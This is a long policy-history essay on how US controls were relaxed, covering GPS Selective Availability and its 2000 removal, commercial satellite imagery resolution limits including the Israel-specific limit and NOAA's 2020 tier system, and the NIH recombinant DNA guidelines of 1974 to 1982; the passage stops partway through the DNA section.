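A GPS satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite, and combines the distances to several satellites to find where it is. According to the National Academies, the military distorted the time by making the satellite's clock run unevenly (dither) and distorted the position by broadcasting slightly wrong orbits (epsilon). Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 80 billionths of a second puts the measured distance out by 24 metres. Military receivers had a security module that undid both distortions.

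The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives typical errors for a civilian receiver, in metres.

| Source of error | With Selective Availability | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Availability | 24.0 | 0 |
| Delay in the upper atmosphere | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Natural clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| All other sources combined | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total error in distance to one satellite | 25.3 | 8.1 |
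| Horizontal position error | 101.2 | 32.5 |

Each total is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so the largest error dominates. The last row doubles the total to account for the typical arrangement of satellites in the sky, then doubles it again to cover about 95% of readings. The estimate of 32.5 metres proved conservative. Early tests without the deliberate error had already given 5 to 10 metres, and in 2000 officials promised 10 to 20.

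The Pentagon defended degrading the civilian GPS signal on the grounds that its own receivers were accurate to about 21 metres. It argued that if an enemy could get 30 metres from the free signal, the United States would keep little of its advantage.

The deliberate error was meant to protect American forces in wartime, but it hindered them in the first war after the system began. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, the military had too few military receivers for its own troops, so it set the error to zero in September 1990 to support operations in the Persian Gulf and did not restore it until July 1991. It reduced the error again during the occupation of Haiti.

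### How a reference station removes the error

Differential GPS uses a second receiver, at a known position, to measure the error and broadcast a correction. For example, a coastal station might calculate from its surveyed position and the satellite's broadcast orbit that the satellite is 21,000,000 metres away, while the signal's travel time implies 21,000,024 metres. The station broadcasts the 24-metre difference, and a nearby ship subtracts it from its own measurement to the same satellite. Doing this for every satellite in view removes most of the error. The station needs no secret key, and it can correct both atmospheric error and error the Pentagon adds deliberately.

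The military could make this harder but could not prevent it. Because dither kept changing the error, a correction soon went out of date. The National Research Council put the typical acceleration of the error at 0.004 metres per second squared. If the station also sends the error's current rate of change, the correction will be wrong after *t* seconds by

½ × 0.004 × *t*² metres.

Keeping the remaining error below 0.2 metres required a new correction every 10 seconds with Selective Availability, compared with every 22 minutes without it. Stronger dither would have gained the military little, because a correction every three seconds would have been enough even if the error had accelerated ten times as fast. False orbit data caused errors that varied from place to place, so corrections became less accurate with distance from the station. Networks of stations dealt with this by correcting each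 satellite's orbit separately.

By 1995, commercial and government services offered accuracy of about one metre in the United States and most populated parts of the world. The Coast Guard, then part of the Transportation Department, was building a network for ships. The Federal Aviation Administration planned one for aircraft, and the Army Corps of Engineers also planned a network. These agencies were spending money to remove an error that another part of the government deliberately added to GPS signals.

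Defense officials replied that enemies were more likely to use the plain signal, which took less skill, and that American forces could find and destroy a hostile reference station or jam its broadcasts. The National Research Council found this unconvincing. A station was cheap and small, took less than an hour to install, and could broadcast in short bursts that were hard to detect. Anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could probably set one up. An enemy seeking to terrorize a city did not need the correction, since accuracy to within 100 metres was enough.

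### The 1996 directive

Two expert studies in 1995, both titled *The Global Positioning System*, recommended that the military learn to jam GPS locally, but they differed on whether to keep the deliberate error in civilian signals in the meantime. The National Research Council's committee wanted the error set to zero immediately and the feature that produced it deactivated after three years. RAND, in a study for the White House, advised keeping the feature until the military had demonstrated countermeasures.

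RAND was cautious even though its analysts called the present threat minor. They found that Selective Availability made little difference to short- and medium-range ballistic missiles because the missiles' other errors were too large. They worried more about future cruise missiles, and thought that weapons using differential GPS could appear within 12 to 18 months. They also conceded that the spread of differential GPS was making the arguments for leaving Selective Availability on in peacetime outdated.

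Jamming the civilian signal risked depriving American troops of GPS too. The civilian signal used one radio frequency, while the military's encrypted signal used that one and a second, so in principle American forces could jam the first and navigate by the second. But most military receivers had to pick up the civilian signal before they could lock on to the encrypted one. The National Research Council judged existing countermeasures inadequate, though it thought the military could prepare for such jamming in less than three years. By advising that the deliberate error be dropped at once, the council accepted a period in which neither protection would be fully in place.

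Congress also pushed for a substitute for Selective Availability. UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, a reprint of text agreed by House and Senate negotiators, contains a ban on Selective Availability after 1 May 1996. The ban would lapse if the Pentagon submitted a plan, with dates, for denying GPS to hostile forces without hindering civilians. The clause required only a plan, so the Pentagon could keep Selective Availability on while it developed the substitute.

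The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive NSTC-6*, issued on 28 March 1996, set out Clinton's intention to end Selective Availability within a decade, after giving the military time and resources to prepare. In effect, Clinton took RAND's advice to wait but added a deadline. From 2000, the President would decide every year whether to continue Selective Availability, on the Defense Secretary's advice. The directive also ordered the Pentagon to develop ways of preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use.

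### The switch-off

In December 1998 Arthur Money, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, asked the military's joint staff for a plan to end the deliberate error in the civilian GPS signal. The staff worked on it for 14 months with the armed services and intelligence agencies, and on 17 February 2000 recommended setting the error to zero. The White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) quotes Money as saying that the policy had always been to wait until the United States could counter an adversary's use of the signal, and that a final test of the new defence had convinced the department shortly before the staff's report.

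Defense Secretary William Cohen sent a recommendation to the White House on 26 April. The President's national security and science advisers, Samuel Berger and Neal Lane, passed it on two days later, according to papers published by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026). They reported Cohen's view that Selective Availability had "minimal military utility", far outweighed by the benefits of a better civilian signal. They also wrote that the risk of hostile use was low and that the Pentagon could block GPS regionally if an unexpected threat appeared. Their staff had described the decision as "not risk-free" but acceptable, partly because enemy weapons that used GPS for targeting had not appeared as expected.

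Clinton approved the change that day, and the military removed the error from every satellite during the night of 1 May. Existing receivers became up to ten times more accurate without any modification. Clinton kept the option of restoring the error, and the military's own signal stayed encrypted. In his public *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited the low threat and the demonstrated ability to deny the signal regionally.

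Money told reporters that jamming GPS during a conflict in the Balkans would not disrupt it for users in Berlin or Athens, but he would not explain how the jamming worked or how large an area it covered. The government has also withheld almost all of Cohen's memo, so outsiders largely have to trust its claim that the tests succeeded.

### Customers and rival systems

*A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a summary of the RAND work, reported that the civilian market was about three times the size of the military one by 1995. The government estimated sales for 2000 at $8 billion and the number of receivers in use at more than four million. An accurate basic signal would save many customers the several hundred dollars that a differential receiver added to the price. RAND doubted that Selective Availability was holding the market back much,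 because falling prices drove sales more than accuracy did. Manufacturers nevertheless wanted a more accurate signal.

Foreign systems gave the government another reason to relax its restriction. Russia's GLONASS satellites broadcast to civilians without deliberate error, and the Research Council expected a full set in orbit by the end of 1995. A full set would have made the American restriction easy to avoid, but many of the satellites failed in the following years and were not replaced, so GLONASS was a weaker alternative by 2000 than the Council had expected.

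The European Union was deciding whether to build its own system, Galileo. At the May 2000 briefing, James Baker, who ran the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, said that foreign systems were "not really a driver" of the U.S. decision on GPS accuracy. But Berger and Lane had told the President in a private memo that the decision might influence the Europeans and that they hoped to discourage Galileo. The memo is better evidence of motive than Baker's public statement. The decision did not stop the Europeans from building Galileo.

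### Did the new defence cause the decision?

The GPS case largely meets the test for defensive maturity. According to the Pentagon, the defence already worked before the rule changed. Officials cited it, and the department that would have to deal with misuse recommended the change. In the encryption case, officials were still hoping to develop the tools they would need.

The push to end Selective Availability came before regional jamming, however. Clinton had promised to end it four years before the final test, in a directive whose stated aims included private investment and wider civilian use. Hans Binnendijk, who handled the issue at the National Security Council, described the same sequence in an interview published as ADST's *The Un-Dithering* (2020). American industry wanted the accurate signal, so the White House asked the Pentagon how else it could protect itself, and the Pentagon's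 answer was regional jamming. Binnendijk said the commercial reason was by far the biggest, followed by competition from Galileo.

Binnendijk probably gives the White House too much credit. The joint staff began its work in December 1998, before Binnendijk joined the council in 1999, and Money told reporters that the Defense Department had initiated the change. But the order to develop a substitute came in the 1996 directive, which supports the claim that civilian demand came first.

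Without jamming, the military would probably have kept Selective Availability beyond 2000. The deadline was still six years away, and Money described the ability to deny the signal as the only condition holding up the decision. Jamming therefore best explains the date and why the Pentagon agreed. The restriction was going to end anyway, because differential GPS was making it less useful every year and civilian users were paying for it.

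The Pentagon needed jamming whether or not the civilian signal improved, because jamming could also block differential corrections and GLONASS, which Selective Availability could not affect. Jamming was therefore not simply a replacement for Selective Availability, and by Cohen's own assessment the military had given up little that needed replacing. The absence of enemy GPS weapons is harder to interpret. The danger may have been smaller than officials had feared, or the deliberate error may have helped to discourage such weapons.

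### The 2007 decision and the limits of jamming

The government kept the ability to restore the error for several more years, although officials repeatedly said that they did not intend to use it. In 2007 an advisory board objected to plans to include the feature in the next generation of satellites, GPS III. Its chairman, the former Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, said he could not "conceive any scenario in which SA has any credibility today", according to Government Executive's *Pentagon urged not to use ability to degrade GPS signals* (2007). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported that the board also thought keeping the feature made other countries distrust GPS. That September the government decided to buy GPS III satellites without it, which made the 2000 decision permanent, according to the official GPS website's *Selective Availability*.

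Anyone can use jamming, the defence that replaced Selective Availability. Six months after the switch-off, Bond (2000) pointed out in *The Significance of SA Off* that jamming reliable enough to protect American soldiers could also threaten airliners. GPS signals are so weak when they reach the ground that, by Bond's figures, a five-watt transmitter could drown them out up to 200 kilometres away. A spoofer, which imitates the signal and sends false positions or times, could also disrupt aircraft over a wide area. The technical point was sound, though Bond was speaking to supporters of Loran, an older ground-based navigation system, and so had a reason to stress the weaknesses of GPS.

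In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have used jamming to throw American GPS-guided weapons off course, which shows that jamming GPS locally can work against a capable military. But interference has also disrupted airliners over the Baltic, well outside the fighting. Selective Availability would not have protected those aircraft, since a jammed receiver gets no usable signal. Its removal did encourage more people to depend on GPS, so outages do more harm. To deny an enemy satellite navigation, a military now also has to jam the Russian, European and Chinese systems, which many ordinary phones can receive.

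## Satellite imagery limits, 1992 to 2023

Private companies need a US government licence to photograph the Earth from orbit, and for years the licences also capped the sharpness of the pictures they could sell. Two of these controls were designed to relax as other suppliers' products improved. A 1996 law required American pictures of Israel to be no sharper than those foreign companies sold, and a 2020 rule based each satellite's licence conditions on whether other suppliers already offered similar data. Both made foreign availability part of the control itself, whereas in the earlier cases it was an argument for changing a control.

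### What a sharper picture shows

The usual measure of resolution is ground sample distance, the width of ground covered by one pixel. A smaller distance means a sharper picture, and halving it puts four times as many pixels on the same object. The table uses a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide.

| Resolution | Pixels covering the car | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 2 | New buildings and farmland, but not a car |
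| 1 metre | 8 | Probably a vehicle, but not what kind |
| 50 centimetres | 32 | A car; pits dug by looters at an ancient site |
| 25 centimetres | 130 | The make of the car |

The point about looters' pits comes from *Higher resolution satellite imagery of Israel and Palestine*, by Zerbini and Fradley, two archaeologists who needed pictures sharper than one metre to find such damage. The claim about the make of a car comes from a 2014 Reuters report, reproduced by NICT, a Japanese research institute. That claim may be optimistic, because Reuters relied on an interview with the head of a company that sold the pictures.

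### Licences and the power to stop collection

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 authorised the Commerce Secretary to license private imaging satellites. The licensing office is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), a Commerce agency. In March 1994, before any privately owned American imaging satellite was in orbit, President Clinton issued a directive that made licences easier to get. The White House's *Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994), a fact sheet on the directive, noted that more countries were building their own imaging satellites or trying to buy the data.

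The directive also let the government order companies to stop photographing a particular area for a set period, a power known as shutter control. Unlike a resolution limit, which applies all the time, shutter control let the government license a sharp satellite and still hold back its pictures in a war. By June 2000, pictures from the best commercial satellite, the American IKONOS, were on sale at a resolution of 82 centimetres.

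By 2013, companies could sell images as sharp as 50 centimetres to anyone, but only the US government could buy sharper ones. That May, the American company DigitalGlobe asked the Commerce Department to lift the limit (Clark, 2014, *DigitalGlobe cleared to sell sharpest images to all buyers*). The trade publication SpaceNews reported that the company cited growing competition, especially from aerial photography, which faced few such restrictions. Commerce passed the request to the White House, and in April 2014 the intelligence agencies said they supported it.

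Commerce approved the request in June. DigitalGlobe could sell 40-centimetre pictures immediately and 25-centimetre pictures once its next satellite, WorldView-3, had been operating for six months, as Via Satellite's *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014) reported. WorldView-3's best resolution was 31 centimetres, so the new limit was looser than the company's best satellite required.

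DigitalGlobe's request and competition from aircraft explain the 25-centimetre limit better than competition from foreign satellites, whose sharpest images in Zerbini and Fradley's survey were at about 50 centimetres in 2014. The intelligence agencies' support suggests that the security risk was acceptable. But the agencies also bought DigitalGlobe's images, and may have benefited if their supplier had more private customers.

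### How the 2020 rule assigns a tier

Until 2020, government agencies negotiated most licence conditions in private, and the conditions were permanent. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which replaced that system, notes, for example, that American licences prohibited satellite radar images sharper than 50 centimetres while some foreign companies sold them at 24. NOAA pointed out that if it relaxed a limit only after foreign companies had passed it, American companies could at best match them.

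NOAA had first proposed to sort satellites into low and high risk by technical criteria, but dropped the idea after companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The Space Review called the final version surprisingly favourable to the industry. NOAA justified that version by the growth in foreign systems, from about 29 in 2006 to more than 250 that had since begun operating or were planned. The second figure overstates foreign competition in 2020, because some planned satellites never fly.

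The rule works in four steps:

1. The company describes its satellite, including the sharpest picture it can take. NOAA judges this capability and ignores the business plan, so a satellite that can take one-metre pictures counts as a one-metre system even if its owner intends to sell only five-metre ones.
2. NOAA compares the satellite's raw data with what buyers can already obtain "readily and consistently". Resolution is only one factor. NOAA also considers how often the satellite passes over a place, which wavelengths it records and what restrictions foreign governments put on their own suppliers. The test is whether a customer would accept one product in place of the other.
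3. Within seven days of telling the company that its application is complete, NOAA puts the satellite in one of three tiers. The Defense or State Department can challenge the choice, but only through an official at least as senior as an assistant secretary.
4. NOAA decides on the licence within 60 days and presumes that it will grant it. It cannot refuse because the satellite is too capable.

| Tier | Who already offers similar data | Conditions |
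|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, usually a foreign supplier | Basic legal duties and the limit on pictures of Israel |
| 2 | Only US-licensed companies | Tier 1 conditions, plus shutter control and limits on detailed pictures of other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | Tier 2 conditions, plus any temporary conditions that Defense or State requests |

Tier 1 satellites are exempt from shutter control because a customer could get similar images from a supplier that the US government cannot order to stop. When a foreign company catches up with a Tier 2 satellite, NOAA can move the satellite to Tier 1. It does not move the satellite back if the foreign company later goes out of business.

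Temporary conditions in Tier 3 are meant to give the government time to protect itself, for example by changing how it hides sensitive activity. The Department of Defense or State has 21 days to propose a condition. It initially lasts at most a year after the government receives data good enough to evaluate the satellite, and NOAA can extend it twice, by up to a year each time. After that, it can continue only if the Secretary of Defense or State personally requests it.

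The deadline is based on the assumption that the government will have a defence ready within three years. NOAA argued that the restriction should normally end then even if the defence was incomplete, because foreign companies would probably be developing the same capability. In the GPS case, by contrast, the Pentagon kept the civilian signal degraded until it had tested a substitute.

### The conditions that expired in 2023

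The first temporary conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. NOAA removed 39 of them, including all those then in force on one common type of radar satellite, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023). Restrictions on some kinds of imaging shrank to cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface.

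A few conditions stayed at the Defense Secretary's request, and the Secretary has to justify them every year. Conditions normally lasted one year, so those that ran until July 2023 had apparently received both extensions. The security agencies seem to have used all the time the rule allowed, then let most of the restrictions lapse. It is not clear from the announcement whether they had found defences or could not justify keeping the conditions.

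The same tiers and time limits were still in force in August 2026, according to *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. The supply of imagery has been less steady. In July 2026, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet Labs, an American company, had restored its Middle East imagery.

### The limit on pictures of Israel

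The special limit for Israel followed several years of Israeli lobbying. In 1994 an American company planned a ground station in Saudi Arabia that would have received sharp pictures of the whole region. After members of Congress objected, the company promised in May 1995 not to photograph Israel. Clinton had declassified more than 860,000 old spy satellite pictures in February 1995, and in June 1996 one of them, showing Israel's Dimona nuclear reactor, appeared on the front page of the country's most-read newspaper. Senator Jon Kyl introduced the limit in the Senate the next day.

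The law, known as the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, allows satellite pictures of Israel to be licensed only if they are "no more detailed or precise" than pictures available from commercial sources. Officials took "commercial sources" to mean foreign ones. In practice the law also covered the Palestinian territories and the Golan Heights. NPR (2023) pointed out that no such limit protects the United States.

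NOAA first set the limit at one metre, reasoning that Russian film images sold at two-metre resolution were as good as digital images at one metre. In July 1998 the State and Commerce Departments overruled NOAA and set the limit at two metres. In *Licensing of Private Land Remote-Sensing Space Systems* (2006), NOAA promised to review foreign supply at least once a year. Zerbini and Fradley found evidence of only one review over the next decade, in 2007, which left the limit unchanged.

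Sharper foreign pictures went on sale in 2012. The European company Airbus operated two French satellites, Pléiades, and processed their 70-centimetre pictures to 50 centimetres. These pictures eventually covered all of Israel and the Palestinian territories, as did those from Kompsat-3, a South Korean satellite launched in 2012. A second South Korean satellite, launched in 2015, offered 40-centimetre pictures after processing, but its archive covered only 6% of Israel when Zerbini and Fradley did their survey.

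The American limit stayed at two metres. Zerbini and Fradley wrote to the regulator in March 2017, and by August NOAA's advisory committee had recorded that a review would begin. In October 2018, NOAA's *Notice of Findings Regarding Non-U.S. Commercial Availability of Satellite Imagery* left the limit unchanged. It acknowledged that foreign satellites took sharper images but said that very few of those images were for sale. Customers had to apply for them, and the terms often prevented buyers from sharing them.

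A second review reached the opposite conclusion in June 2020. Brothers (2020) reported in *Kyl-Bingaman Update* that NOAA had contacted 16 satellite operators and resellers. Five sold pictures of Israel sharper than two metres, seven did not, and four gave no clear answer. NOAA measured 12 free samples and found that the sharpest had a resolution of 40 centimetres. In July the Department of Commerce's *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) made 40 centimetres the new limit.

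The limit had therefore lagged the foreign market by about eight years. For most of that time, a foreign buyer could get images with 16 times as many pixels per unit of area as an American satellite company could legally sell.

### Why the limit took eight years to move

According to SpaceNews, Brothers said pictures from some foreign operators had become easier to get since 2018, often through resellers. That is probably part of the explanation. When Zerbini and Fradley tried to buy pictures from American resellers in 2017, one refused at first, then agreed. Another would not sell them the French pictures but offered sharper Korean ones.

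The limit had never applied to American resellers of foreign pictures, because they did not need a licence, but some evidently thought it did. The limit therefore made foreign pictures harder to buy in the United States, and NOAA could treat that difficulty as evidence that they were not readily available.

The wording also gave officials wide discretion. NOAA never said how many sellers or pictures made imagery "readily and consistently" available, and in 2020 five sellers out of 16 were enough. The 2018 finding might have been defensible for the newer Korean satellite, which had photographed little of Israel, but much less so for Pléiades, whose pictures the United Nations had used to assess damage in Gaza in 2014. Google Earth, an American service, was also showing unblurred Pléiades pictures of part of the West Bank.

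Few people with influence had a reason to press for a change. DigitalGlobe had got its worldwide limit relaxed in 13 months, but pictures of Israel were a small market, and asking for a looser limit there risked a political fight. NOAA had too few staff for the number of satellites it regulated. Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network that campaigned against the limit, suspected pressure from the Commerce Department and the White House in *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, but offered this as speculation. Israel did object to the 2020 change, fearing that sharper pictures would help its enemies find targets, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel reportedly worried as US allows higher resolution satellite imagery*.

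Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, credits the change largely to the archaeologists' campaign. The timing supports this. NOAA began its first review in ten years a few months after the archaeologists wrote, and in 2019 one of their allies questioned the advisory committee before it confirmed a second review. NOAA has not explained why it looked again.

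The 1996 law was supposed to adjust the limit automatically, but the limit changed only when an official made a finding, so delay kept the old one in place. The temporary conditions of 2020, by contrast, ended unless someone justified an extension. That difference probably explains their punctual removal better than any change in the technology. The move from Tier 2 to Tier 1 still depends on NOAA noticing a foreign rival. NOAA has made this easier to check by publishing regular benchmarks, such as *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023), and companies can submit their own evidence.

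When Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, American companies still could not release images of the country sharper than 40 centimetres. An executive at the radar company Umbra told Payload, a space industry publication, that NOAA had by then lifted its resolution limits everywhere else.

### Does the least careful supplier set the limit?

If a limit on American imagery depends on what foreign companies sell, a foreign company with no interest in American security can loosen it by selling a sharper picture. NOAA's method for setting the limit on images of Israel made this more likely because it excluded suppliers whose governments restricted the resolution of what they sold, leaving those under the loosest rules. NOAA then used the resolution of the sharpest of 12 samples as the limit for every American company, although Commerce said several sources could supply pictures that sharp.

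NOAA replies that limiting American companies does not prevent harm if an enemy can buy an equivalent picture elsewhere. The limit only sends the enemy's money to a foreign supplier, and it may encourage new suppliers to set up abroad. Requiring pictures to be readily and consistently available also stops one obscure seller from setting the standard.

This reply works well for a single picture of a fixed target, such as a reactor, because one foreign picture reveals nearly everything. It is weaker for troops on the move, because an enemy needs new pictures every few hours and each additional satellite shortens the wait. The 2020 rule partly accounts for this by comparing how often satellites return and how much they can photograph. But once a satellite is in Tier 1, the government cannot use the rule to make its owner stop taking pictures during a war, even if the foreign company that justified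 the tier has agreed to stop or has closed.

The government could also try to reduce the foreign supply. Under the older export procedure, a President who kept a control despite foreign availability had to negotiate with the supplying countries. Under the imaging rule, Defense and State can appeal a tier on security grounds, but no one has to ask the foreign government to restrain its own company.

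## Recombinant DNA rules, 1974 to 1982

In 1976 the US government restricted experiments that joined genes from different organisms, and from the end of 1978 it lifted most of those restrictions. Scientists themselves had asked for the rules, and over the same years some of them tested whether the danger was real. The main reason officials gave for relaxing the rules was that they had learned the technology was safer than they had thought, a claim they did not make in the export cases. However, the first large relaxation came before the most direct experiments were published.

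These rules also differed from export controls in purpose. They governed what American researchers did in their own laboratories. The people who wrote them worried much more about accidents than about hostile use, and were not trying to keep any adversary behind.

### How the technique works and what could go wrong

Besides its main DNA, a bacterium often carries small rings of DNA called plasmids. A researcher cuts a plasmid open with an enzyme and mixes it with DNA from another organism, cut in the same way. Some of the pieces join into a new ring. The researcher puts this ring into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides. The added DNA is usually one gene or less, in a cell with thousands of its own, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

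In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), a history by the former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), adds that some early polio vaccine had contained SV40. Scientists who reviewed the evidence in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancers among the several million people who had received it.

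A working group later described three ways animal DNA in a bacterium could do harm. The bacterium might make a poisonous product, it might become more virulent or able to live in new places, or the DNA might move from the bacterium into plant or animal cells.

### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that such bacteria did not already have. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The pause had no legal force. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, publicly promised to stop experiments of the first kind that were already under way. Some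 Europeans suspected that the Americans, who had the first results, were trying to keep everyone else out of the field.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Few of them knew much about infectious disease. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on epidemics of gut infections, asked the members of one panel which of them had handled germs that could cause an epidemic, they admitted they had too little experience. Anderson and a colleague also presented evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb such points.

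On the third evening a lawyer explained how the courts might hold scientists liable for an accident, which made them more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day they approved a statement that most work could go ahead with safeguards. Four or five voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* summarises the two principles they adopted: researchers should plan containment as part of the experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. A new NIH committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

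### The 1976 guidelines

NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They banned some experiments outright, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms and the cloning (copying in bacteria) of genes for potent toxins. For the rest, they set a required level of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | The normal practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
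| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain steps |
| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reached into through gloves, with further barriers around them |

The guidelines also required biological containment, the use of bacteria that would struggle to survive if they escaped. The lowest level, EK1, was ordinary K-12 with approved plasmids or viruses. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it dependent on nutrients scarce in nature and sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 required additional tests to confirm the weakness. Curtiss's laboratory built the first approved EK2 strain.

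The EK2 standard allowed no more than one cell in 100 million to maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so at that limit a one-millilitre spill would leave about 10 such cells on average. A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000, which helps explain why experiments above ten litres needed special permission.

NIH could enforce the guidelines only by withholding its money. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, but private companies did not have to follow them.

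### Falmouth and the usual laboratory strain

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether inserted DNA could make K-12 cause disease, and concluded that it could not. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to settle in the gut, resist the body's defences, do damage and spread to other people, and each step depends on several genes working together. K-12 had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost so much of its ability to live in people that one added gene would not restore everything it lacked.

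This conclusion changed minds. Curtiss, who had wanted tighter restrictions in 1974, told NIH in 1977 that K-12 posed little danger. That October, one of the scientists behind the pause wrote that the evidence no longer supported the fear of new organisms spreading widely. The main change was that people who understood epidemics had now examined the evidence, some of which was older than the guidelines. No single decisive experiment seems to have persuaded either scientist.

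The finding was also narrower than accounts of the meeting suggested. Some participants told NIH that they had agreed about K-12 itself, but not about whether it could pass a plasmid to a hardier strain in the gut. The finding settled nothing about other host organisms or DNA from viruses.

Virologists from the United States and Europe met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 and concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less so. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025), the organisers did not officially invite Britain's regulatory group, whose members included laboratory workers and representatives of the public.

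Supporters of looser rules also pointed out that, by about 1978, more than 250 investigations had caused no known harm. This was weaker evidence than it sounds. If each investigation had a chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be (1 − *p*)^250, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The record could therefore rule out only risks larger than roughly one in 80 per investigation, and only if someone would have noticed the harm. That is little comfort when the possible harm is an epidemic, so the biological argument about K-12 mattered more.

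### The tumour-virus experiments

Polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in rodents, allowed a more direct test. Mice catch it easily, and even a tiny dose leaves antibodies in their blood. If bacteria carrying the complete viral DNA could not infect a mouse, it would be hard to argue that bacteria carrying a fragment of a less infectious virus could.

At NIH, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues put polyoma DNA into plasmids in a weakened strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others, and no mouse became infected. Purified plasmids with one copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice either, but the viral DNA became infectious again once an enzyme cut it out. In a companion experiment, the researchers put two copies of polyoma DNA, joined end to end, into a bacterial virus, and this material did infect some mice. Overall, they judged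 that cloning had made the viral DNA many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus.

The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading scientists, had proposed a similar test in February 1976. The test took two years and required approval from the British regulators and help from the high-security laboratory at Porton Down. The researchers measured how well plasmids containing polyoma DNA infected cultured mouse cells. Cassata and de Chadarevian report that none was as infectious as plain polyoma DNA and that most were significantly less so.

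The American biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* in December 1979 whether such experiments had assessed all the risks. The experiments had clearly not done so. The double copy had infected mice, though inefficiently, by a route that does not exist in nature. The tests also covered only one virus and a few carriers. Because they measured infection, they could not show whether a bacterium that made a hormone or a toxin in someone's gut would cause illness.

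The people running the tests were not neutral. EMBO wanted to measure the risk, but it also wanted results that would allow looser rules, and Martin and Rowe had helped to organise the Ascot meeting. Even so, they chose a virus that gave the hazard a fair chance to appear, and they published the result that went against them.

The NIH team's main polyoma results appeared in March 1979, and EMBO's committee received its final results in February 1980. NIH had already loosened the guidelines substantially in December 1978. Officials may have known some of the American findings by then, but the arguments from Falmouth and Ascot better explain the timing. The polyoma results more plausibly explain why NIH continued to loosen the guidelines afterward.

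### How the rules loosened

The December 1978 revision lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those that NIH considered least dangerous. NIH also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In exchange, NIH involved a wider range of people in oversight. At least six of the 25 voting members of the national committee had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment, and each local committee needed two members from outside the institution.

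From then on, anyone could propose a change. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a public meeting, the committee voted, and an NIH official made the decision. Talbot lists 13 sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982. By then NIH had exempted most experiments with E. coli K-12, lowered the containment level for many others, and stopped requiring prior approval in many cases.

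NIH published its first plan for a programme of risk studies in April 1979, four months after the main relaxation of the rules. A more cautious agency would have published the plan before relaxing them. But because NIH revised the rules often and in small steps, it could have stopped if a study had found a hazard.

Officials' belief that the hazard was small explains the relaxation better than improved containment does. Weakened bacteria were a real safeguard and were available before the rules changed. If officials had relied on them, they would have kept requiring them while relaxing the standards for buildings. Instead, they let researchers return to ordinary E. coli K-12 for most work, which makes sense only if they thought the work itself posed little danger.

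### Foreign laboratories, Congress and companies

Foreign competition influenced which rules NIH changed and when. In late 1977 a French control commission approved an experiment with DNA from adenovirus, which causes respiratory infections, in a P3 laboratory. The American rules required a P4 laboratory for such work, and few existed. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, told an NIH hearing in December 1977 that the American rules were too strict for viral DNA. The Ascot meeting took place about six weeks later, and NIH adopted most of its recommendations.

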